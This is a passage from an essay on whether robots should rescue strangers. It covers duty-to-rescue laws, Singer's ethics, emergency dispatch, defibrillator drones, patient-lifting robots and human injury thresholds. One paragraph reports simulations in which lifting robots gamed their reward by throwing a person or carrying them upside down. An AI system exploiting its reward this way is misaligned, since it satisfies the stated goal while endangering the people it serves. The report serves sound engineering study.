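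Under the common law, a person who creates a danger must deal with it, and that duty would close Susan Calvin's loophole. Canada has a wider rule for traffic. Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) requires the operator of a vehicle that has been in an accident to stop and offer help to anyone who is hurt, regardless of who was at fault. Lawmakers could easily extend that rule to delivery robots.

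Someone who begins a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care, partly because other people may see that help has arrived and leave. The emergency button on Huntington Park's police robot could have prevented help in a similar way, because a person who pressed it might have waited for officers instead of phoning them. A button that doesn't work can therefore be worse than no button. If such a delay had harmed someone, a lawyer could have argued that the police had offered help and failed to provide it.

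Some places have gone further and passed laws that require people to help strangers. The table summarises four of them, from Vermont Statutes' *Emergency medical care*, Minnesota Statutes' *Good Samaritan Law* (2025), section 323c of the German criminal code, and the French government's guide for the public, Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?*

| Place | Who must help | When the law excuses them | Highest penalty |
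|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm | Helping would be dangerous or would interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping | $100 fine |
| Minnesota | Anyone at the scene of an emergency who knows that another person faces or has suffered grave physical harm | Helping would endanger them or others | $300 fine |
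| Germany | Anyone whose help is necessary in an accident or emergency, if it is reasonable to expect it of them | Helping would put them in considerable danger or breach other important duties | One year in prison |
| France | Anyone aware that another person is in imminent danger | Helping would put them or others at risk | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or more if the victim is under 16 |

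The American laws have had little effect. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists Minnesota, Rhode Island and Vermont as the three states with a broad duty to rescue, and notes that such laws have not been vigorously enforced. Rhode Island's penalty can include six months in prison, according to Kaufman's *Duty to Assist*. A 2009 Vermont bill, *H.289*, would have raised that state's fine to $1,000, but the fine is still $100.

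German prosecutors do use their duty-to-rescue law. In 2016 an 83-year-old man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen and hit his head. Four customers did nothing to help him before a fifth called for help, and he died a week later. Prosecutors charged all four, according to Scottish Legal News' *Germany*, and a court fined three of them. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports fines of €2,400 to €3,600. The defendants said they had thought he was a homeless man sleeping.

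A cleaning robot in that lobby would probably have steered around him and carried on, and no safety standard would have required it to do more.

### Ease and safety

None of these laws requires heroism. The French guide gives the example of a woman trapped in her car in a fast, rising river after a collision. The other driver calls the emergency services but doesn't go in, and prosecutors can't charge him because a rescue would have endangered him.

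Now suppose that he has a robot that can swim. Sending it would endanger the robot but not him, and the French exception covers risks to people, not to their property. (The robot might injure the woman while pulling her out, but that is a separate problem.) The owner of a capable robot therefore loses his best excuse for not helping. German law leaves more room for argument, because the duty depends on what is reasonable to expect of someone, and a court might not expect a person to lose a robot that cost a year's wages. Courts would have to decide how much property a person must risk for a stranger, a question that seldom arises when the only property at risk is the rescuer's clothes.

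Vermont's exception for important duties to others would also excuse the owners of some robots. It would presumably cover a hospital robot taking blood to an operating theatre, but not a robot taking ice cream home.

### Whom the duty could bind

A robot can't be guilty of a crime, so a duty to rescue would have to bind a person or a company. The most likely candidate is a human operator watching through the robot's cameras, who knows about the danger and can act remotely. Vermont's duty seems to cover the operator, since it applies to anyone who knows that another person is in danger. Minnesota's applies only to people at the scene, and a court might not accept that a remote operator was there.

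Companies are harder to hold liable. German criminal law applies only to human beings, but French courts can also convict companies. Minnesota's law defines "person" to include corporations. The definition appears among the provisions that protect rescuers from lawsuits, but its wording covers the whole section, including the duty to help.

In all four places, though, the duty depends on someone knowing about the danger. If a robot runs without supervision and sends no alert, nobody at the company knows that a stranger is dying in front of it. A company could avoid the duty by making sure its robots never sent alerts. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring makers to design any robot with cameras and a data connection to recognise and report obvious emergencies. That rule would bind the maker before the robot went on sale, and nobody would have to prove what anyone knew during the emergency.

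An owner can also acquire the duty during an emergency. If the shopping robot messages its owner that a man has collapsed on the pavement, and the owner tells it to hurry home, the owner has knowingly abandoned the man and could face prosecution in France or Germany.

### How many people a robot could reach

A robot's abilities remove excuses for not helping, so a faster robot might seem to owe help to more people. At 5 km/h, a brisk human walk, a robot can travel 417 metres in five minutes and so reach anyone within an area of 0.55 square kilometres. At 30 km/h, it can travel 2.5 kilometres in the same time and cover 19.6 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the speed, so a robot that is six times as fast can reach 36 times as many people. At 20 km/h, the maximum in ISO's standard, it could reach 16 times as many as at walking speed.

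Cardiac arrest is a useful emergency to count because a few minutes can decide whether the patient lives. In 2020, Jan-Thorsten Gräsner and colleagues reported that rescuers in 28 European countries attempt resuscitation outside hospital about 56 times a year per 100,000 people. Paris has about 20,000 residents per square kilometre. At those rates, the slow robot's circle would contain 11,000 people and 6 such arrests a year. The fast robot's circle would contain 393,000 people and 220 arrests a year, or one every 40 hours.

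These figures are too high in one way, because robots can't travel in straight lines through buildings. Most cardiac arrests also happen at home, behind a locked door and perhaps up several flights of stairs. But the figures leave out every other emergency, including falls, fires and fights.

### Singer's pond

The philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" contains the best-known argument that being able to help creates a duty to help. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer based this on the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle makes no exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. Singer therefore concluded that people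 in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief, and he thought fast transport and communication had removed any practical excuse for favouring those nearby.

Critics object that Singer's principle demands too much. There are always more children to save, and someone who saved every child he could would have little time or money left for his own life. Singer accepts that the principle is demanding but doesn't think this shows it is wrong.

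The objection is weaker for robots, which have no lives of their own to give up, but it still applies to their owners. If a fast robot attended 220 cardiac arrests a year and each call took half an hour, its owner would lose it for 110 hours, often while he needed it. Singer's principle would require him to accept this, which would give him a reason to buy a slower robot.

Liam Murphy, a philosopher of law, argues that nobody has to do more than their fair share, meaning what they would have to do if everybody else did theirs. This limit is awkward to apply to famine relief, because most people don't give their share and children die whom a more generous donor could have saved. It suits robots well, because an emergency service could avoid much of that problem by assigning each call to one robot.

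To estimate a fair share, suppose that Paris has 1,000 robots scattered at random and that a dispatcher sends whichever one can reach the patient first. The city has about 1,180 of these cardiac arrests a year.

| Robots in the city | Arrests a year within five minutes of one robot | Calls a year for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 slow | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 fast | 220 | 1.2 |
| 900 slow and 100 fast | 6 for a slow robot, 220 for a fast one | 0.3 for a slow robot, 9.4 for a fast one |

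If all the robots are equally fast, a higher speed gets help to strangers sooner but doesn't change how often an owner loses his robot. The nearest robot would be about 160 metres away on average, a distance that a slow robot would cover in two minutes and a fast one in 20 seconds. In the mixed city, a tenth of the robots are fast, and they receive four fifths of the calls.

Greater ability therefore increases a robot's duty only if it is more able than the others around it. Even then, its owner would lose less than five hours a year to 9.4 half-hour calls. The duty becomes heavy only when almost no other robots have the same abilities, as will be the case for the first few buyers.

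### Limiting the burden

A law could also limit the duty by distance, much as Minnesota's covers only people at the scene. If a robot had to respond only within 100 metres, it would face about one cardiac arrest every three years in Paris, whatever its speed. Owners could easily predict that burden. But the law would excuse a fast robot 110 metres away that could arrive in 13 seconds, while requiring a slow robot 90 metres away to make a trip of more than a minute. A limit on travel time would make better use of fast robots, but it would give their owners more to do.

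Dispatch by the emergency services needs no fixed limit, because the dispatcher can see who is closest and whether anyone has already gone. This approach has human precedents. In a written question, a member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, put the chance of surviving a life-threatening emergency in the street at about 4%, and proposed mobilising nearby volunteers and protecting them legally. Canadian air law requires pilots to make their aircraft available for search and rescue. However, a system that can send any private robot anywhere would be a tempting target for hackers and would let the state use cameras in many people's homes. Owners might reasonably insist that it call only on robots already outdoors.

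The least demanding rule would only require a robot to call for help. Washington State has a similar rule for people who are present when a crime seriously injures someone. Under Code Publishing's *Failing to summon assistance*, they commit an offence if they could safely have called for help but didn't, and nobody else was calling. Minnesota counts a call to the police or an ambulance as reasonable assistance. A robot can call while it continues its errand, so its owner loses almost nothing.

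False alarms are the main drawback. If each of 1,000 robots made one mistaken call a week, the emergency services would receive 52,000 a year, 44 for every real cardiac arrest. A person could check the calls first. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a patrol robot that goes to a possible incident and streams video to a security officer. The officer then notifies the police or dismisses the alert if, for example, the supposed fight is a game of frisbee. Security companies may also be moving towards relying more on people. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that at least 13 of 21 known security robot programmes have ended, and that Knightscope has bought a company that supplies human guards. Huntington Park kept its robot, though, and in 2024 Knightscope announced a sixth year there.

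Calling for help is also sometimes not enough. French courts can require a person both to call for help and to step in, according to the justice ministry's reply in the Assemblée nationale, which cites a 2013 ruling. At the tram stop, the woman would die before anyone answered the phone. A sensible law might require every robot to call, and to do more only if a dispatcher sends it or it can tell that help would arrive too late.

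Owners would accept any of these rules more easily if they were paid, as Russell suggested for Harriet. In the Paris illustration, compensating owners €10 an hour would cost the city about €6,000 a year. If one call in a thousand wrecked a €20,000 robot, replacements would add about €24,000 a year, which is still very little for a city of two million.

The two American states, however, protect people who help in an emergency from lawsuits only if they don't expect payment and don't behave very badly. An owner who accepted €5 for a rescue might therefore lose his immunity and have to defend himself in court over a broken rib. Minnesota Statutes make an exception for payments to members of volunteer organisations, and lawmakers could add a similar one for owners whose robots respond to a dispatcher.

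### Staying out of the way

In a burning building, most robots would help more by staying out of the way than by attempting a rescue. Suppose 200 people have to leave along a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Fire engineers commonly assume that a crowd can move at up to about 1.3 people per second for each metre of usable width, so the 200 people would need about 103 seconds. If a robot half a metre wide had stopped against the wall, they would need about 154 seconds. A no-harm rule that makes robots freeze when people come close could therefore trap people behind the robots.

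A rescue rule could make an evacuation worse. If every robot in the building followed Asimov's First Law, they would all go up the stairs toward whoever was still inside while everyone else was coming down.

Driverless cars have already got in rescuers' way, and San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023. Most of the cars had stopped because their software couldn't determine how to proceed, and stopping is the safe response in most other situations. Since 2017, the section of German law that punishes people who fail to help has also punished those who obstruct rescuers.

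Robots can also mislead people. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people to a meeting room, one at a time. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it get lost.

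In a small follow-up, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past it, two stood beside the robot and waited, and only two left the way they had come in. No participant was in real danger, and some may have suspected this. The robot also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which may have had the same effect as "POLICE" on the robot in Huntington Park. People seem to assume that whoever labelled a robot made sure it could do the job.

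A robot that nobody has tested as a guide should therefore give no directions during an evacuation. It should leave the escape route, or stop in a doorway or alcove that nobody needs. An exception makes sense if someone is lying in an empty corridor and no firefighter is near, because then the robot isn't blocking anyone. Otherwise, it can probably help most by giving firefighters information. For example, if a hotel's delivery robot passed a man in a wheelchair on the fourth floor two minutes before the alarm, it can tell them where he was without moving.

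## Rescue by fast or strong machines: what the body can take

The emergency services in western Sweden already send drones to help strangers. When a caller reports a suspected cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a drone carrying a defibrillator, a device that can shock a heart back into a normal rhythm. The pilot lowers the defibrillator by winch from 30 metres up, and someone on the ground has to fetch it and use it.

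### Drones that arrive before the ambulance

In the first trial, in the summer of 2020, drones took off for 12 of 53 alerts and delivered a defibrillator in 11 cases. They arrived before the ambulance in seven of those cases, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds (Karolinska Institutet, *Drones delivered defibrillators to patients with suspected cardiac arrests*). Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023), in *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, then followed five drones that covered about 200,000 people between April 2021 and May 2022.

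| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Alerts for a suspected cardiac arrest | 211 |
| A drone took off | 72 |
| It delivered a defibrillator | 58 |
| It arrived before the ambulance | 37 of the 55 with both times on record |
| The patient really was in cardiac arrest, and the ambulance crew treated it | 18 |
| Someone attached the defibrillator before the crew arrived | 6 |
| It gave a shock | 2 |
| The patient was alive 30 days later | 1 |

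When the drone arrived before the ambulance, it did so by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. A patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% with each minute without treatment. But the one survivor, a 71-year-old man who collapsed while shovelling snow, also had help from an emergency doctor who happened to be passing and started chest compressions, and from a neighbour who fetched the defibrillator. The ambulance crew reached him 44 seconds after the first shock. *Use of a Drone-Delivered Automated External Defibrillator in an Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson, 2022) says it is uncertain whether the drone affected the outcome.

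Four years later, researchers still don't know whether these drones save lives overall. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that studies have shown that drones arrive faster, but have not shown that they improve survival. Drones aren't always faster than ambulances. In the Danish city of Aalborg, drones took a median of 4 minutes 47 seconds, while ambulances took 3 minutes 25 seconds, according to *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*.

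The biggest avoidable loss in the Swedish study came after the drone arrived. In 12 of the 18 real cardiac arrests, nobody attached the defibrillator in time. Emergency dispatchers seldom mentioned it to callers, partly because they feared that someone alone with the patient would stop chest compressions to fetch it. After the team trained dispatchers, the share of cases in which someone attached the defibrillator rose from 27% to 50%.

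Neighbours can also realise without being told that someone needs help. Tech.eu's *Everdrone helps save another life with drone-delivered defibrillator in Sweden* (2026) reports that in September 2026, two people in Askim saw a drone in ambulance colours near a house and went to help. One fetched the defibrillator while the other helped with compressions, and the patient was home within three weeks.

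Everdrone, a private company, developed these drones and operates them alongside the region's public ambulance service. The patients were not its customers, and the service did not depend on whether they had paid for anything. For practical reasons, drones didn't fly during the 2021–22 study in rain or strong wind, when the local airport's control tower was closed, or to buildings of more than five storeys. If someone collapsed in a taller building, the emergency services still sent ambulances, firefighters and volunteers. By November 2026 the drones covered about 15% of the region's population, according to HealthDay's *Drones Could Soon Fly Blood, Defibrillators And Medicine To Patients* (2026).

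### Two swimmers at Lennox Head

In January 2018, two boys aged 16 and 17 got into trouble in a three-metre swell off Lennox Head, on Australia's east coast, about a kilometre outside the area that lifeguards patrolled (*Drone saves drowning boys in a world first*, The New Daily, 2018). Lifeguard Jai Sheridan flew a drone to them and dropped a rescue pod, which they held on to while they made their way to shore. He told Surf Life Saving NSW that the launch, flight and drop took "about one or two minutes", and that lifeguards would normally have needed a few minutes longer to reach the swimmers.

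A company called Little Ripper had developed that drone, the bank Westpac sponsored it, and the state government was paying for drones on that coast mainly to look for sharks. The boys didn't have to be Westpac customers to be rescued.

Neither kind of drone touches the person it helps, which avoids most of the risk of injury and leaves the person free to refuse. But neither can save people who need a machine to take hold of them. An unconscious swimmer can't hold on to a pod, and a man who collapses alone at home can't attach a defibrillator to himself.

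### Robots that pick people up

Engineers have been building robots to lift people since the 2000s. Two Japanese robots, RIBA and ROBEAR, could lift a patient out of bed in their arms. *CART-MPC* (2025) puts the payload of such robots at up to 80 kg, but notes that safety concerns and their large size have kept them out of regular use. They also needed a carer's help, for example to lift the patient's legs and adjust the robot's preset movements to the patient's height.

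In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid called AIREC lifted a mannequin from a hospital bed into a wheelchair without a carer's help or any other human intervention. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and the robot can't carry more than about 35 kg. It was replaying movements it had learned in simulation, and some attempts failed. The researchers estimate that each shoulder motor would need to supply about 375 newton metres to hold a 50 kg person, but AIREC's are rated at 220.

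In their simulations, Miller and colleagues first rewarded the robot for getting the person closer to the wheelchair by any means. Some versions threw the person through the air, and one carried the person upside down by the ankles. They fixed this by cutting the reward whenever the robot's hands and forearms strayed too far from the person's body. A rescue rule that required only getting the woman at the tram stop out of the tram's path would have the same flaw, because throwing her would satisfy it.

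Casualties are harder to lift safely than patients, since they may have injuries that nobody has found yet. BEAR, a robot for the US Army, can carry up to 227 kg in its arms. But Saputra and Kormushev (2018) warn in *ResQbot* that lifting a casualty this way could worsen a neck or spine injury, because the arms don't support the whole body. Their robot slides a conveyor belt under the casualty, starting at the head, instead of lifting them. A person steers the robot by remote control.

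ResQbot got the dummy on board in all 90 trials. The measurements come from the moment the belt first touched the head, when the neck is most exposed. In the roughest trial, the head moved 5 cm at up to 0.16 metres per second, with a peak acceleration of about 4 m/s² and a force of about 41 newtons. All were below the published head and neck injury thresholds that Saputra and Kormushev used. Loading this gently is slow, since 0.16 metres per second is about a ninth of walking pace.

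If a casualty may have a broken neck, rescuers try to keep the head and shoulders in line as they roll the body. In *Bi-manual Stabilization of the Cervical Spine for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Peiros, Bohley and colleagues had a Unitree G1 humanoid hold a dummy's head while a person rolled the torso. With a medical adviser, they had set a limit of 10 degrees on how far the neck should move out of line in any direction.

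| Who held the head | Largest twist in a roll (median) | Largest bend in a roll (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.7° | 7.6° |
| Novices | 9.6° | 10.6° |
| Robot that predicted the torso's movement | 9.9° | 23.4° |

The robot could therefore prevent twisting about as well as a novice, but it let the neck bend more than twice the limit. It also grasped the head in only 9 of 14 starting positions, mostly those directly in front of it. The G1's small size was part of the problem. For now, a casualty with a possible neck injury is safer if an untrained passer-by holds their head than if this robot does.

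A robot can be better prepared to lift its own user than a stranger, because at home it can learn the user's height, weight and bad shoulder, and rehearse the lift. It would have to guess all of that about a man lying in the street.

### Why contact limits don't fit a lift

An 80 kg person weighs about 785 newtons. The contact limits for industrial robots allow 140 newtons on a trapped chest, so a robot that kept every point of contact below that limit would need six supports to lift the person.

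ISO's contact limits are too low for lifting people because ISO chose them to protect factory workers in accidental collisions. A man in a burning room would accept a good deal of pain to get out. A robot that bumps into someone should stop or back off, but that response is wrong for a lift, because a robot carrying a man down a staircase would drop him if it let go. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, excludes lifting people from its scope.

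Pressure is a better guide than total force to what the body can take, because it depends on how widely a robot spreads the load. *Loop closure grasping* (Barhydt, Osele and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with inflatable tubes that grow under a person, fasten at the far end and then deflate to form a sling. The machine lifted a 74.1 kg volunteer about 25 cm off a bed with a total force of about 727 newtons, five times the chest limit. But when the researchers grew one of the tubes under a 79.4 kg dummy, the highest pressure they measured was 17 kilopascals, about a seventieth of what the industrial limits allow on the breastbone. The comparable figure for ordinary patient slings is more than 26.7 kilopascals.

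A robot can injure someone's joints even with a soft grip. In *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body*, Peiros, Chiu and colleagues (2023) planned how a robot should move an unconscious person's arm, and capped the force at 150 newtons at the shoulder and 400 at the elbow. The shoulder cap is a low estimate of the force that could dislocate the joint. Dragging an 80 kg man across a floor takes about 314 newtons if friction equals 40% of his weight. Pulling him by one arm would therefore put slightly more than twice the capped force on his shoulder, and pulling both arms equally would still slightly exceed the cap at each shoulder.

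The same arithmetic applies at the tram stop. If the woman weighs 60 kg and is walking at 1.4 metres per second when the robot catches her arm, stopping her within 30 cm takes an average force of 196 newtons, and stopping her within 50 cm takes 118. The limit is conservative for someone who is awake, since her muscles help to hold the joint together. Still, a robot that sees the danger early enough to give her the extra 20 cm can pull her much less hard.

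### Catching someone who falls

Stopping distance matters even more when someone falls from a height. After a 10-metre fall, a person is moving at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. If a rescuer stops her over a distance *d*, her average deceleration is

*a* = *g* × 10 m / *d*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The average force on her body is slightly higher than this suggests, because the rescuer also has to support her weight.

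| Stopping distance | Average deceleration | Time to stop | Average force on an 80 kg person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 *g* | 0.07 s | 16,500 N |
| 1 m | 10 *g* | 0.14 s | 8,600 N |
| 2 m | 5 *g* | 0.29 s | 4,700 N |

People have survived much more than 20 *g*. In 1954 John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode a rocket sled whose sudden stop subjected him to a peak deceleration of about 46 *g*, and he recovered. But he was strapped upright in a seat. The spine is weaker when the force runs along it. Ejection seats push pilots upwards at around 15 to 20 *g*, and a substantial minority of those pilots fracture a vertebra.

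The rules for safety harnesses are a closer comparison, because they concern ordinary workers who fall. American rules cap the peak force on the body at 8,000 newtons, and European standards cap it at 6,000. If a robot stopped a falling person over a distance of half a metre, the average force would be more than twice the American limit. Stopping the person over 2 metres could meet both limits, as long as the peak force wasn't much higher than the average.

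A standing robot can't provide 2 metres of stopping distance. Its arms can drop about 1.2 metres from chest height before they hit the ground, so the average deceleration would be 8.3 *g* and the average force 7,300 newtons. That is 21 times the heaviest load AIREC can hold. The arms would also have to be moving down at nearly 50 km/h when they met her, or the force at first contact would be far higher than the average. Her head, which weighs about 4.5 kg, would pull on her neck with more than 400 newtons unless the robot supported it too.

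Stronger arms wouldn't solve this, because landing on arms that held perfectly still would be little better than landing on the pavement. With a few seconds' warning, a robot would do more good by dragging a thick mattress under the window.

### Speed and the people in the way

A fast robot can reach more strangers in time, but it can also hit people on the way. Its kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a 60 kg robot carries about 58 joules at 5 km/h and 2,080 joules at 30 km/h, which is 36 times as much. Hitting someone at 5 km/h is like falling on them from 10 cm, and at 30 km/h it is like falling from 3.5 metres. If the person weighs as much as the robot and the two don't bounce apart, about half the energy goes into bending and crushing them both.

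The Swedish results help show how much danger an urgent trip can justify. The drones took off 72 times, and at most one person survived because of them. If a ground robot made 72 similar trips at 30 km/h and killed one pedestrian, it would have saved nobody on balance. The drones could average 48 km/h because they flew above people's heads most of the way, and they carried parachutes in case they failed.

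A robot can vary its speed during a trip. Covering 500 metres takes one minute at 30 km/h and six minutes at 5 km/h. If the robot travels at 30 km/h but slows to 10 km/h for the 100 metres where people are about, it arrives after 84 seconds. That is 24 seconds later than at full speed, but if it hits someone on the busy stretch, it does so with a ninth of the kinetic energy.

### Breaking ribs to save a life

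Chest compressions are the clearest case of a justified injury. A rescuer must push an adult's breastbone down by at least 5 cm, about 100 times a minute, which takes several hundred newtons of force. Autopsy studies often find broken ribs in more than half of adults who received compressions. Rescuers accept this injury because the patient will almost certainly die without compressions, ribs heal, and no gentler method works.

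Machines already give chest compressions. When the ambulance crew reached the man who had been shovelling snow, they strapped a mechanical compressor to his chest. He left hospital after a week with pain from the compressions but no lasting brain damage. A robot that obeyed the industrial contact limits could not have pressed hard enough to help him.

The justification depends on the patient being in cardiac arrest. In 63 of the 211 Swedish alerts, the patient's heart was still beating. A robot that started compressions on an alert alone would hurt many people who didn't need them. A defibrillator guards against this mistake by analysing the heart's rhythm and giving a shock only if one could help. HealthDay describes a case in Florida in which a woman attached a drone-delivered defibrillator to her husband about four minutes before the ambulance came. The device detected a rhythm that a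 shock can't correct, and he died.

Before lifting a casualty, a robot should similarly check that staying put is more dangerous than being moved. Moving a man with a broken neck could paralyse him, a risk worth taking if he is in a burning car but not if he is lying on a quiet pavement. If the robot can't tell which is more dangerous, it should keep traffic away and wait for an ambulance.

### Consent and refusal

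Benjamin Cardozo, the judge in the Buick case, had dealt with consent in a 1914 case about a hospital patient. He wrote that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to his own body, and that a surgeon who operates without his consent commits an assault. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon can't wait.

Both parts of that rule suit robots. If a man is unconscious, a robot can presume he would agree to be rescued, as Sarathy and colleagues suggested for someone in the path of a car. If he is awake and there is time, it should ask, and if he says no, it should leave him alone and call for help. At the tram stop there is no time, so the robot has to act first and explain afterwards. Children, and people too drunk or confused to understand the danger, are harder cases. A human on the line could help the robot decide if the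 danger allowed a minute's delay.

Someone who refuses a robot's help may still want to be rescued. An old woman on a smoky landing might be terrified of a machine with its arms out but willing to go with a firefighter. The robot could offer her a mask or light the way to the stairs, much as the drone at Lennox Head gave the boys something to hold.

A robot may also fail to recognise a refusal. To prepare AIREC for patients who have spasms, Miller and colleagues pushed the person's chest at random with 300 to 500 newtons in some simulations. The robot learned to hold the body more tightly. A person struggling to get free would push in much the same way, and a robot with this training might only tighten its grip. It would need another way to recognise that she wanted to get down, such as a spoken "stop", and would then have to put her down gently instead of letting go.

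### One trade-off for owner and stranger

Russell considered giving a robot's owner extra weight, but that weight doesn't affect whether the robot should break someone's ribs to rescue them. Let *B* be the expected benefit of a rescue to the patient and *H* the expected harm to the same patient. An impartial robot goes ahead if *B* is greater than *H*. A robot that counts its owner *w* times as much as a stranger rescues its owner if *wB* is greater than *wH*, which is the same condition. A robot that favors its owner in this way therefore has no reason to be rougher or gentler with its owner than with anyone else.

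A robot that protected its owner's money might leave a stranger to die if the owner would have to pay for ribs broken in the rescue, since in most places nobody could sue over the failure to rescue. Protecting rescuers from lawsuits, as Minnesota and Vermont do, removes much of the motive to hold back.

The danger to passers-by is a more serious problem. Suppose hurrying raises the patient's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000 but creates a 2-in-1,000 chance of killing someone on the pavement. An impartial robot would slow down, but a robot that gave its owner's life four times the weight of a stranger's would hurry if the patient were its owner, because it would weigh the benefit as 4 and the risk as 2. People on the pavement would then face more danger because the patient owned the robot. A fixed speed limit near people, whoever the patient is, would prevent this.

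A robot that applies the same trade-off to everyone can still treat people differently. If its owner has brittle bones or has refused resuscitation in writing, the robot should take that into account, and it should do the same for a stranger when it can. It could look for a medical bracelet before lifting him, or ask the people with him.
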